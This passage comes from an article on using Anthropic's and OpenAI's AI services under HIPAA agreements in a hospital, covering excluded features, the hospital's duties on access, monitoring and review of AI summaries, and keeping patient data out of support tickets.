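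Anthropic's system returns an error for most excluded features if a HIPAA-ready customer tries to use them. If a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement requests an excluded feature, the system allows the request, and the feature's own retention rules apply.

### What stays with the hospital

OpenAI warns that accepting a BAA doesn't alone make a customer's application HIPAA compliant. Under its guide, the hospital is responsible for controlling who can log in, securing its devices, backing up its records and monitoring how its staff use the service. Monitoring staff use might have caught the employee who added her ex-husband's letter. Neither company's misuse monitor does this, because it requires knowing which employees are caring for which patients. Hospitals usually check access logs to see whether the person who opened a record was treating the patient.

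The hospital also has to check the summaries, because one that leaves out a penicillin allergy could injure a patient without resembling misuse.

The developer has to keep even the five flagged letters out of support requests. OpenAI prohibits patient data in these requests, and under Anthropic's BAA, support tickets should not contain it either. A developer who wants to show the provider why requests keep failing has to reproduce the fault with an invented patient.
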